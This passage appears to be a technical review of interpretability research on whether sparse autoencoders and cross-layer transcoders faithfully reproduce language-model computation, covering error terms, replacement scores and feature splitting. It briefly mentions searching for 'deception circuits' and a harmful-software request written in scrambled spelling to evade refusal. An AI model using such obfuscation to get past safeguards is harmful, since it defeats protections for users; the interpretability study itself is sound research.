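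These experiments are usually coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically change several features at once and choose the layers where this has the largest effect, but their graphs imply much more detailed predictions. An experiment can therefore support the outline of an explanation without testing most of the graph.

Experiments also cannot show what the replacement model has missed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of researchers who look for "deception circuits" in a proxy and find none. Those researchers cannot conclude that the original model has none. To conclude that, they would need a nearly complete copy of the model, and on the proxy view a replacement model need not be one.

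### A different computation with the same results

On the divergence view, a replacement model reaches the right outputs by steps that the original model doesn't use. The clearest argument for taking this view seriously is in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note by one of the researchers behind CLTs. Olah describes divergence as a serious risk that researchers may be able to reduce, and asks readers to place low confidence in the note's claims.

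The risk arose when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. SAE features may be inconvenient for studying computation, but if they are clear and add up to the original vector, they are a valid description of what it contains. A transcoder is also a hypothesis about how a layer computes its output from its input. That hypothesis can be false even when the outputs match, just as many different algorithms can sort a list correctly. In Olah's toy model, a transcoder developed a special feature for a repeated data point in its training data, although the original network processed that point like any other.

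A transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the original model's, because it must match the original after every layer and has only one nonlinear step in which to match each layer. Olah notes that two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program. CLTs are less constrained, because their cross-layer connections let them match every layer's output without reproducing the steps in between.

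It is often hard to tell whether an odd mechanism comes from the model or from the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that models seem to choose a rhyme for "bent" using features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. They do not know whether the model really combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

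Olah sorts objections to SAEs and transcoders into two groups, faithfulness and simplicity, though many objections involve both. The first group holds objections that the transcoder's mechanisms are not the model's. In the second, critics accept the mechanisms but object that the description is more complicated than necessary, for example because many separate features stand in for one continuous structure. Olah worries more about faithfulness, because people learn false things from an unfaithful transcoder, while a needlessly complicated one only makes the model harder to understand.

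Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features seemed to become narrower as the CLTs grew. This may be only a problem of simplicity, because each narrow feature may still correspond to something the model does.

Addition is harder to classify. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs contain lookup features rather than this helix method, such as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

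Some lookup features may be unavoidable. A feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each of the two numbers, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore compute "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same constraint applies to the model's neurons.

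The lookup features might therefore describe what the model does with the helix accurately but at unnecessary length, which would be a problem of simplicity. But suppose someone set the model's internal state halfway between 6 and 7. If the model's answer shifted smoothly while the lookup features jumped from one answer to another, that would be a problem of faithfulness.

### The structure is already in the neurons

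The case for transcoders depends partly on the belief that neurons are too polysemantic to be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. These comparisons used the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector, which lack the special status that neurons have because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Earlier work also used a noisy method to estimate which units matter. After changing both, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons that were about as small and accurate as circuits of SAE features.

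Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model. If they work as well as learned features, a replacement dictionary may add error with little benefit.

Shabalin and Piotrowski make a related argument in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, based on the finding that many of the transcoders' most active features closely match single neurons. They doubt that dictionary learning can untangle superposition within a layer. Transcoders find some clear features that neurons lack, such as features for particular two-word phrases, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these. They are more hopeful about superposition across layers, which they would study by grouping related neurons. On their view, a larger network could still exist, though transcoders may not be able to find it.

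Small circuits of neurons are weaker evidence against a larger network than they may seem. Suppose a neuron helps to detect plural subjects in one sentence and French place names in another. The circuit for each sentence could be small and accurate even though the larger network has two units where the model has one neuron. The result from Arora and colleagues is mainly evidence about whether researchers need a learned dictionary to trace a particular behavior. They also compared neurons with SAEs, not with transcoders.

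### Where the views part

The entries below list observations that would count against each view. Most are inferences from the views, not commitments their holders have made.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Errors that persist as dictionaries grow and that the model needs in order to predict well, or a working mechanism that features cannot describe |
| Proxy | Hypotheses from graphs that fail in the original as often as hypotheses from cheaper methods |
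| Divergence | A copy that responds as the original does to perturbations and to inputs unlike its training data |
| Neuron | Features unlike any neuron that recur in independent runs and have effects in the original that single neurons do not explain |

For the reconstruction view, the kind of error matters as well as the amount. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes between nonlinear SAE error and error due to linear features that the dictionary has not yet learned. Adding features should remove the second kind, but there is no such reason to expect it to remove nonlinear error. The table's mention of a working mechanism comes from Smith, who adds that people can often rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer. Making the definition vaguer also makes the hypothesis predict less.

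The proxy and divergence views can both be right, because researchers can still get good hypotheses from a replacement model that works differently from the original. The reconstruction and neuron views also overlap, since Elhage and colleagues expected some features to have neurons of their own. The sharpest conflict is between the reconstruction and divergence views. People who hold them can agree completely about how well a copy predicts ordinary text and still disagree about what happens when someone disturbs the copy.

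### Why neither failure nor success is decisive

Building a replacement model tests the hypothesis together with several assumptions about the method. One is that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to detect what each unit responds to. Another is that the sparsity penalty favors the units of the larger network. When a construction fails, any of these assumptions could be the reason.

An example adapted from Smith shows how the penalty can favor the wrong units. Suppose the larger network behind a layer has six units, for red, blue, green, circle, triangle and square. Each writes a vector of length 1, at right angles to the others, and every training input has one color and one shape. A dictionary could learn these six units, or it could learn nine features, one for each combination. A red triangle activates two of the six units, but only one of the nine features, which writes a vector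 of length √2. With c and λ both set to 1 in the CLT's penalty, the results are:

| | Six true units | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Error on colored shapes | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty per input | 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 | tanh(√2) = 0.89 |
| Output for red with no shape | the red vector | nothing |

If the dictionary had enough features, training would favor the nine combinations. The red-triangle feature reaches its threshold only when red and triangle are both present, so the dictionary outputs nothing for red alone, while the original layer outputs the red vector. A researcher who tested red alone would see the copy fail, even though the larger network in this example is real.

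The same dictionary shows that a replacement model can score well without matching the true network. On colored shapes it has no error and fewer active features than the true network, so the usual measures rank it higher. Smith, crediting the researcher Leo Gao, notes that a wide enough dictionary could even have a separate feature for every data point. It would then reconstruct its training data almost perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works.

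Failures are more informative when dictionaries with different activation functions, penalties and widths all fail in the same way, because a flaw in one method would not explain that. A success is better evidence for a larger network if it would be unlikely without one. For example, if transcoders could imitate a network with random weights just as well, their success on a trained network would mean little. Barez and colleagues list the lack of comparisons with simple baselines, including random activations, among the field's common weaknesses.

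They also recommend interchange interventions, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one input to another and see how the output changes. In the example above, copying "red" from a red triangle to a blue circle should produce a red circle. This swap is possible with the six units but not with the nine combinations, which have no separate feature for red.

Even if a replacement model passed every such test, other replacement models might pass them too. Smith notes that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that wide enough dictionaries will settle on one true set of features, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Olah's later toy transcoder did recover nearly the true units when its training data contained no repeated point, but that network was far simpler than a language model. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should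 expect a unique description. If several sparse networks passed the same tests, each might be a good guide to the model, but researchers would have no special reason to think that any one of them was the network the model is simulating.

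## How much of the model's behavior is reproduced

If a CLT has recovered the part of the larger sparse network that performs the MLPs' computation, a language model should keep working when the CLT replaces its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their 18-layer research model without correcting the CLT's errors. With the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues still gave this figure for full replacement in their November 2026 review.

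### What the 50% measures

The test prompts were harder than ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One such prompt is "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", which continues with "coupled".

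The confidence limit lowers the match rate compared with ordinary text because it removes easy tokens, such as the last piece of a common name, which even a poor copy would probably get right. Requiring the model to be right probably raises the match rate. When a model is wrong, it has often spread its probability over several tokens, and a small error in the copy can change which one is most likely.

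Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the original is right and confident on 40% of tokens, right but less confident on 30%, and wrong on 30%. If the copy matches it on 90%, 50% and 40% of the tokens in these groups, respectively, it matches on 63% of all tokens. The published figure covers only the second group, where the match in this example is 50%.

The selection also prevents a fair comparison of accuracy. It includes only prompts that the original gets right, so the original's accuracy is necessarily 100%. The copy is wrong whenever it disagrees, which makes its accuracy 50%. The sample excludes any prompts that the copy gets right and the original gets wrong.

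Checking whether the top tokens match is a coarse test. If the original gives "coupled" a probability of 70% and the copy gives it 30%, the two still match as long as the copy gives no other token more than 30%. But if the original's top two tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40%, a tiny error in the copy can swap them and produce a mismatch.

The 50% figure also comes only from the small research model. It is not direct evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the CLT reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately.

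### Errors in the MLP outputs

Reconstruction error measures how far a CLT's predictions are from the true MLP outputs. Researchers divide this error by the overall size or variance of those outputs, so a perfect CLT scores 0% and one that always gives the same output scores about 100%.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
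| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 (average active features per token) | 88 | 235 |

The CLT for Haiku had nearly twice the error, even with three times as many features and more than twice as many active at once.

Reconstruction error doesn't measure how errors build up from layer to layer in the full replacement model, which helps explain why a CLT with an error of 11.5% changes the top token on half the prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a 12-layer image model that sorts pictures into 100 categories. Using CLT outputs for the image patches in the last two layers changed 2.5% of the model's predictions, while using them in all 12 layers changed 35.2%.

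Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs with two alternatives. One was a set of PLTs with the same total number of features. The other was the model's own neurons, with every neuron below a chosen activation set to zero so that only the strongest remained. CLTs matched the original's top token more often than PLTs and had lower reconstruction error, and both did far better than the thresholded neurons. (In some later comparisons, neurons have done better than transcoders on KL divergence.)

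Comparing CLTs and PLTs with the same number of features somewhat favors CLTs, because a CLT for an 18-layer model has about nine times as many decoder parameters. With equal training compute, the researchers found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on others.

In both models, reconstruction error fell as the number of CLT features grew. L0 stayed roughly constant in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku, where the researchers had raised the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs. They also trained larger CLTs for longer, so the improvement comes from both more features and more training.

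### Completeness and replacement scores

Two other scores measure how much of the influence in an attribution graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens along paths with no error nodes.

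Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the scores as

completeness = Σᵥ Bᵥ fᵥ / Σᵥ Bᵥ

replacement = Σₑ Bₑ

Here Bᵥ is the total influence of node v on the output, and fᵥ is the share of v's input that comes from non-error nodes. The first formula sums over all nodes that have inputs, including the output itself, which has a weight of 1. The second sums over only the token nodes. Every path traced backward ends at either a token or an error node, so the replacement score also equals 1 minus the total influence of the error nodes.

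In a hypothetical three-step chain, a token activates feature 1, which activates feature 2, which promotes the output. An error node supplies 20% of the input at each step.

| Node | Share of input from non-error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.80 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Every node is 80% explained, so the completeness score, which is a weighted average across nodes, is also 0.80. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Nearly half of the influence on the output therefore comes from error nodes, although features and tokens explain most of each step.

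If a different dictionary covers the same computation with one feature instead of two, and error nodes still supply 20% of the input at each step, completeness remains 0.80 but the replacement score rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The score improves only because errors enter at fewer steps.

This matters for comparing CLTs with PLTs, since CLTs were designed to shorten paths. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example graph of each type, for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone":

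| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single prompt. The researchers also scored graphs for 260 prompts from the Pile, and there too the biggest improvement came from switching from PLTs to CLTs. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

In the example, the two methods explain individual steps about equally well (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs), but the CLT has a much higher replacement score. Path length could account for most of this difference. For the Copenhagen analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. If we treat the "telephone" graphs as simple chains of these lengths, the predicted replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the PLTs,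 both close to the real scores. With paths as short as the CLT's, the PLTs would get 0.56. This is a rough check because the lengths come from a different prompt and real graphs have many paths of different lengths. Shorter paths also raise the score whether or not the original model uses them.

These scores are for graphs before pruning, and the pruned graphs that people read explain less. If pruned nodes count as errors, the 55-node graph mentioned earlier for an invented organization has a completeness score of 0.70, and the 27-node version has 0.58.

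Neither score measures how closely the features would match the model's output without corrections. In the earlier two-layer example, the original model outputs 6 and the full replacement model outputs 5. The error nodes supply a sixth of the influence on the output, so the replacement score is 0.83. If feature B's threshold were 3.2, the full replacement model would output only 2, but the replacement score would still be 0.83 because the graph uses the corrected activations, which keep feature B on.

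### Results from 2026

Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers, so that layers hard to imitate can have more of them. The CLT had about 1.2 million features and left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. On 100 prompts, it had an average completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. Zhuo and colleagues chose the prompts much as Ameisen and colleagues did, but also excluded common tokens and tokens already in the prompt.

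The Qwen graphs have almost the same replacement score as the "telephone" graph, although each step is better explained. In a simple chain with 90% explained at each step, the score would fall to 0.617 after between four and five steps, so the Qwen graphs may have longer paths.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that better reconstruction does not always mean a better replacement score. A JumpReLU CLT left 32.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% for a CLT limited to ten active features in each layer, but it had the higher replacement score (0.589 versus 0.577). The researchers attribute the higher score to the JumpReLU CLT's 452 active features per token, which give influence more paths through the graph.

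Averages across layers can also hide large differences. In the CLT with ten active features per layer, unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues found that, for their own method, doubling the number of features lowered the average unexplained variance by about 11% of its value, which would take it from 27% to about 24%. Doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%.

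With *CLT-Forge*, Draye and colleagues got replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their CLTs still left 20–30% of the variance unexplained, about as much as the Qwen CLT. These scores don't necessarily mean their dictionaries are better, because the models are much smaller and the scores depend on the prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose with length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The cause is unclear, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features.

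*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest match rate. It uses PLTs for Qwen3 models to study how AI agents store and retrieve facts about a user. The replacement for the 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same top token as the original on 98.7% of prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.0004. The replacements for the three larger models matched on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts.

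There are two reasons not to compare this with the 50% result. First, the prompts were very narrow. There were 50 for each of three fixed templates, and in one template the model only had to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Second, Mao and colleagues do not say whether they left out the error corrections. If they included the corrections, the match would be perfect apart from rounding, however poor the features were.

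Rounding can cause visible differences even when the corrections are present. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built replacement models for FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps. When they used a corrected replacement for the first step only, the final latents (the compressed form of the image) had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 with the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers attribute the difference to rounding errors that grew in later steps.

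They also ran a full replacement without corrections, swapping in 32 transcoders at once. On 512 prompts, the average similarity fell to 0.784. The new images kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The test was still partial, since the transcoders covered only 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used transcoders to replace only the difference between the MLPs of two models, a math model and a version of it trained further to reason at length. They replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the math model's and added a small transcoder to each layer to supply the difference. The resulting model's top token differed from the reasoning model's on 13.6% of tokens with an average of 0.1 active features per layer, and on 9.2% with an average of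 ten. These figures come from 5 million tokens of text generated by the reasoning model, not selected for difficulty.

The error was 28.5% with the old MLPs and no transcoders, and 8.5% when the researchers retrained the MLPs themselves on the same data. The transcoders therefore achieved almost all of the improvement available from changing the MLPs. The combined model could also write coherent answers thousands of tokens long, and it typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that the math model had gained from reasoning training. But ordinary dense neurons still did most of the MLP computation. The result shows that a few sparse features can approximate what the extra training changed, but not whether they could do the rest of the MLPs' work.

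### Why there is no single ranking

| Study | What the sparse features replace | Error corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs in an 18-layer model | No | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts |
| Zhuo and colleagues | All MLPs in Qwen3-8B | Yes | Completeness 0.90, replacement 0.62 |
| Draye and colleagues | All MLPs in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Completeness about 0.95, replacement about 0.8 |
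| Mao and colleagues | All MLPs in Qwen3-0.6B | Not specified | Same top token on 98.7% of template prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Changes to the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model | No | Same top token on 86.4–90.8% of tokens |
| Mazur and colleagues | 32 MLPs in an image model | No | Cosine similarity of 0.78 |

Even the studies that report the same measure used different prompts, and unselected text can be easy to match. In Hu and colleagues' results, the original math model, with no transcoders and none of the reasoning training, chose the same top token as the reasoning model on 61% of tokens. The CLT's figure is 50%, but its prompts excluded the easy tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the math model is the more faithful copy.

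Sparsity figures are also hard to compare, because Ameisen and colleagues count the active features in all layers together, while Hu and colleagues average over layers. Ten active features per layer in Hu and colleagues' 28-layer model means 280 per token, more than three times the 88 in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer CLT. A dictionary that is allowed more active features usually reconstructs the outputs better, so its lower error may only reflect the looser limit on features.

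The training goals also differ. Unlike a standard CLT, Hu and colleagues' combined model was trained to match the target's final probabilities and to keep working when its layers were mixed with the target's. When they dropped the training on mixed layers, the error in the model's internal vectors stayed low, but the KL divergence measured with some layers replaced rose substantially. Small errors can therefore change the output a lot if they fall in directions that later layers depend on.

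### What this says about the first prediction

The largest 18-layer CLT fails to reproduce about 12% of the MLP outputs, or 50% of the selected top tokens. In its example graph, error nodes account for about 20% of the influence at a typical important step and 39% of the influence on the output. The Qwen3-8B CLT misses 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and its error nodes account for 10% of the influence at each step and 38% overall. These figures measure different things, and none of them is the share of the model's behavior that is missing. The smallest ones also leave out how errors build up from layer to layer.

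The first prediction was that the copy would work alone and predict text at least as well as the original. Current CLTs don't do this. The selection of prompts may exaggerate the gap, but the CLT lost half of the original's correct answers, and a less noisy version of the same network should keep most of them. A better test would use unselected text and compare how much probability each model gives to the correct next token, which would also count tokens that the copy gets right and the original misses.

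The failure is stronger evidence against these CLTs than against the hypothesis, because researchers limited the CLTs' size and sparsity to reduce cost and keep them readable, and never trained them to run without corrections. Larger CLTs come closer to the original, as we would expect if the reconstruction view were right, but this is weak evidence for the view because wider layers usually imitate any function better.

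## What the error terms contain, and whether more features would remove them

Even a perfect copy of the larger sparse network would not match the language model exactly, because the model's outputs contain interference that the copy's outputs would lack. This difference would count as the copy's error under the usual measures.

The pentagon example shows how large that difference can be. Suppose each of the five features is either 0 or 1 and is active 5% of the time. With arrows of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the two-dimensional network outputs the correct values when one feature is active but makes mistakes when two are, while the clean network would output the true values in both cases.

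| Active features | Two-dimensional network | Clean network | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2.2 |

Two or more features are active on only about 2% of inputs, but averaged over all inputs, the squared difference is about 12% of the squared size of the small network's output. The best 18-layer CLT has nearly the same error, but only by coincidence, since nobody knows how much interference a language model contains. An error of that size would not by itself rule out a perfect copy.

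Training makes this harder to judge. A dictionary is trained to reproduce the model's actual outputs, including the interference. In the pentagon example, a spare feature that responds only when features 1 and 3 are both active could reproduce the mistake exactly. This would reduce the error but make the dictionary a worse copy of the clean network.

Olah makes a similar point about a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of each output's response to a small change in each input. If one active feature occupies ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things the neurons help represent. A good transcoder should reproduce the large component but not the small ones.

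Low error does not reliably indicate success either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can rebuild a single direction v with no error. For example, an SAE could use two decoder vectors, each 80 degrees from v, that lean in opposite directions so that their sideways parts cancel. To produce a vector of length 1 along v, each feature needs an activation of about 2.9. Removing either one leaves a sideways error of about 2.8, so neither feature means much alone. Another SAE could use a pair that leans along a different axis and barely resembles the first. Reconstruction error can also level off long before dictionaries from separate training runs agree, according to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

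The size of the error is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of its source. The main possible sources have different implications for the hypothesis.

| Source of error | Likely effect of adding features | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Error shrinks gradually | Fits it |
| Interference | Error remains, unless the dictionary memorizes it | Follows from it |
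| Signals that are nearly always active | Little | Limits how much of the model is sparse |
| Continuous quantities that lie along a curve | More features cover the curve in finer steps | Suggests that separate units are a clumsy description |
| Limits of the encoder or training | Little | None, because the fault is in the method |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Little without broader data | None until someone trains on such inputs |

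### Dark matter in sparse autoencoders

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that a dictionary cannot explain. Leo Gao and others had found that SAE error falls as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero. Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark studied what would be left in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in late 2024.

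They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. From 300 passages of text, they collected about 247,000 activation vectors and the SAE's error on each. They then fitted a linear map on 150,000 of the vectors to predict the error from the original vector, and tested it on the others. They called the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

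The idea is that a feature missing from the SAE is still a direction in the original vector, so a linear map can often find it. Mistakes the SAE introduces, such as leaving a feature off when it should be on, depend on the vector in a more complicated way. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

With the number of active features held roughly fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error, as we would expect if they were learning missing features. Nonlinear error stayed about constant in the middle layers across SAEs of very different widths, though it seemed to fall somewhat in the other layers tested. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

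Engels and colleagues propose that the error is a sum of three things:

error = missing features + dense signal + mistakes introduced by the SAE

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that nonlinear error may consist mainly of the SAE's own mistakes. To check this, the researchers made artificial activations with known contents by taking SAE reconstructions, removing some features, and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense signal and the introduced mistakes correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed on artificial data made from random directions, so it depends on the data having the right structure.

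Other tests suggest that the two parts differ. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and the features it learned were about five percentage points less interpretable. The differences are modest and don't show that the nonlinear part contains no features.

The second prediction was that a copy's shortfall would either shrink as the copy grew or look like interference. Nonlinear error in the middle layers doesn't shrink much as the SAE grows. When Engels and colleagues added this error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as the error's size would suggest, whereas interference should not help predictions. This doesn't show that the model uses something outside the larger network, because adding the error back would improve predictions in the same way if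 it cancelled a mistake the SAE had introduced.

A better encoder removes little of the error. When a slower search replaced a trained SAE's encoder in choosing the active features for each input, with the decoder vectors unchanged, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear part barely changed. If the error comes from the SAE, the main cause is therefore probably its decoder vectors or its limit on the number of active features.

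Some of what remains may be dense signals, which are active most of the time. SAEs often learn dense features despite the sparsity penalty. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these features tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they removed the space these features occupied and retrained the SAE, it learned few new dense features. This suggests that the dense signals come from the model rather than from SAE training. Some of the signals track position in the text, for example, and others relate to parts of speech or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

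A few dense units would not be a serious problem for the hypothesis. A network with 10 million units and 88 active at a time would still be sparse if a few of them were nearly always on. In the toy models, frequently active features tended to get their own dimensions, so the real model may not store these signals in superposition. A large dense component made of many overlapping signals would be a bigger problem, because the larger network would no longer be sparse.

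### Do transcoders have the same problem?

Engels and colleagues' method does not transfer directly to transcoders, because an MLP's output is a nonlinear function of the input that the transcoder reads. Suppose a transcoder lacks a feature that computes ReLU(p + q − 1). The resulting error would look nonlinear in the input, even though adding that feature would remove it. A fairer test would try to predict the error from the MLP's output, where the missing feature is again a direction.

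SAE results may also exaggerate how much error transcoders must have. In *Sparse Transformer*, the MLP's output is by design a sum of a few known vectors, so a perfect sparse description exists and any error comes from the dictionary or its training. A transcoder's normalized error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the MLP's output, and its decoder vectors matched the true ones about 53% better on average. So at least some of an SAE's error can come from its method, even when the underlying structure is exactly what the hypothesis describes.

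### Whether the model needs what the features miss

If the error were only interference, removing it should do no harm. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing the residual stream at one layer with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the output probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence, and raised the model's loss about two to four times as much.

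A comment on the post interpreted this result more favorably for SAEs. A random vector of length 1 in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream typically has a component of only about 0.04 along any given direction. If later layers filter out small readings, which are probably interference, the random vector will have almost no effect. An SAE error that omits or weakens a real feature is concentrated in a direction that later layers read, so it should do more harm. SAEs with the right directions but imperfect activations would produce this pattern. Gurnee replied that the gap varied too much for such a simple explanation, since some reconstructions were about as harmful as random vectors and others were far worse.

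Later work suggests that the random vectors were a poor comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead used random changes with the statistical structure of real activations, and found that errors from ordinary SAEs damaged predictions about as much as these changes did at the same size. That would make sense if the errors consisted largely of pieces of ordinary activations that the SAE had missed or distorted.

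Gurnee also found a smaller gap for SAEs trained on attention outputs, whose errors did 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as random errors. Replacing one layer's output disturbs the model less than replacing the whole residual stream. Transcoders also replace a single layer's output, so we might expect a similar result for them.

But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoder errors can be unusually harmful. It compared transcoders with two kinds of sparsified MLP, which keep only some neurons active. The transcoders' reconstruction errors were between those of the two kinds, yet the transcoders changed the model's output much more than any of the sparsified MLPs did. Their errors presumably fall more often in directions that later layers use. It is hard to see how interference alone could explain this.

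*What is the functional role of SAE errors* presents preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project on how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their dataset averages in all but the last two layers. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where the full model scores 1.

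The researchers then restored about 25 important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values but left the errors averaged. Performance recovered to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information that the model needs to compute these later features. The researchers suggest that the model may build some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE detects them only when they are complete. The earlier SAEs might also have missed some ordinary features.

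Replacing the errors might simply put the model into unfamiliar internal states, which disrupts later layers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because swapping in errors from a sentence with a different subject pushed the model toward the other verb form. The errors must have contained information about the subject, so it would be wrong to call them interference for this behavior. A larger sparse network could still exist, with units that single-layer SAEs failed to find. CLTs might do better because their features can write to several layers, but the project did not test them.

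### A request in scrambled text

Error nodes can make up almost all of a graph when the input is unfamiliar. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for harmful software in text with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refuses. The features related to refusal are visible at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the words of the request are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal.

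The model evidently decoded enough of the request to refuse it, so those error nodes contain computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT did badly because the prompt was very different from typical text. If the larger network exists, it should have units for reading scrambled words, and a CLT trained on plenty of such text should recover them. If errors persisted after that training, they would be much better evidence against the hypothesis than this one prompt. In practice, though, the example shows a serious limitation, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

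### Splitting and absorption

Adding features fills gaps, but it also changes the features that a smaller dictionary would have learned. General features tend to break up into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Haiku's CLT, for instance, had no single feature for all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". Researchers can group the narrow features by hand, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of work and probably loses information. A smaller CLT would have more general features but capture less of the model's computation.

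Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature replaces a more general one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for U.S. cities and another for New York. Both should be active on "New York", but the sparsity penalty is lower if the New York feature also writes the general city direction and the city feature stays off. If the same thing happens with Los Angeles, the dictionary ends up with a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, which is unlikely to be a unit of the larger network.

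Absorption need not cause reconstruction error or show up in error nodes, because the specific feature writes everything the general one would have. Someone reading a graph may still wrongly conclude that the model did not treat New York as a city.

### When a feature is a curve

Some quantities, such as length or position, vary continuously, and it is unclear how many units should represent them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input is tokens, not characters.

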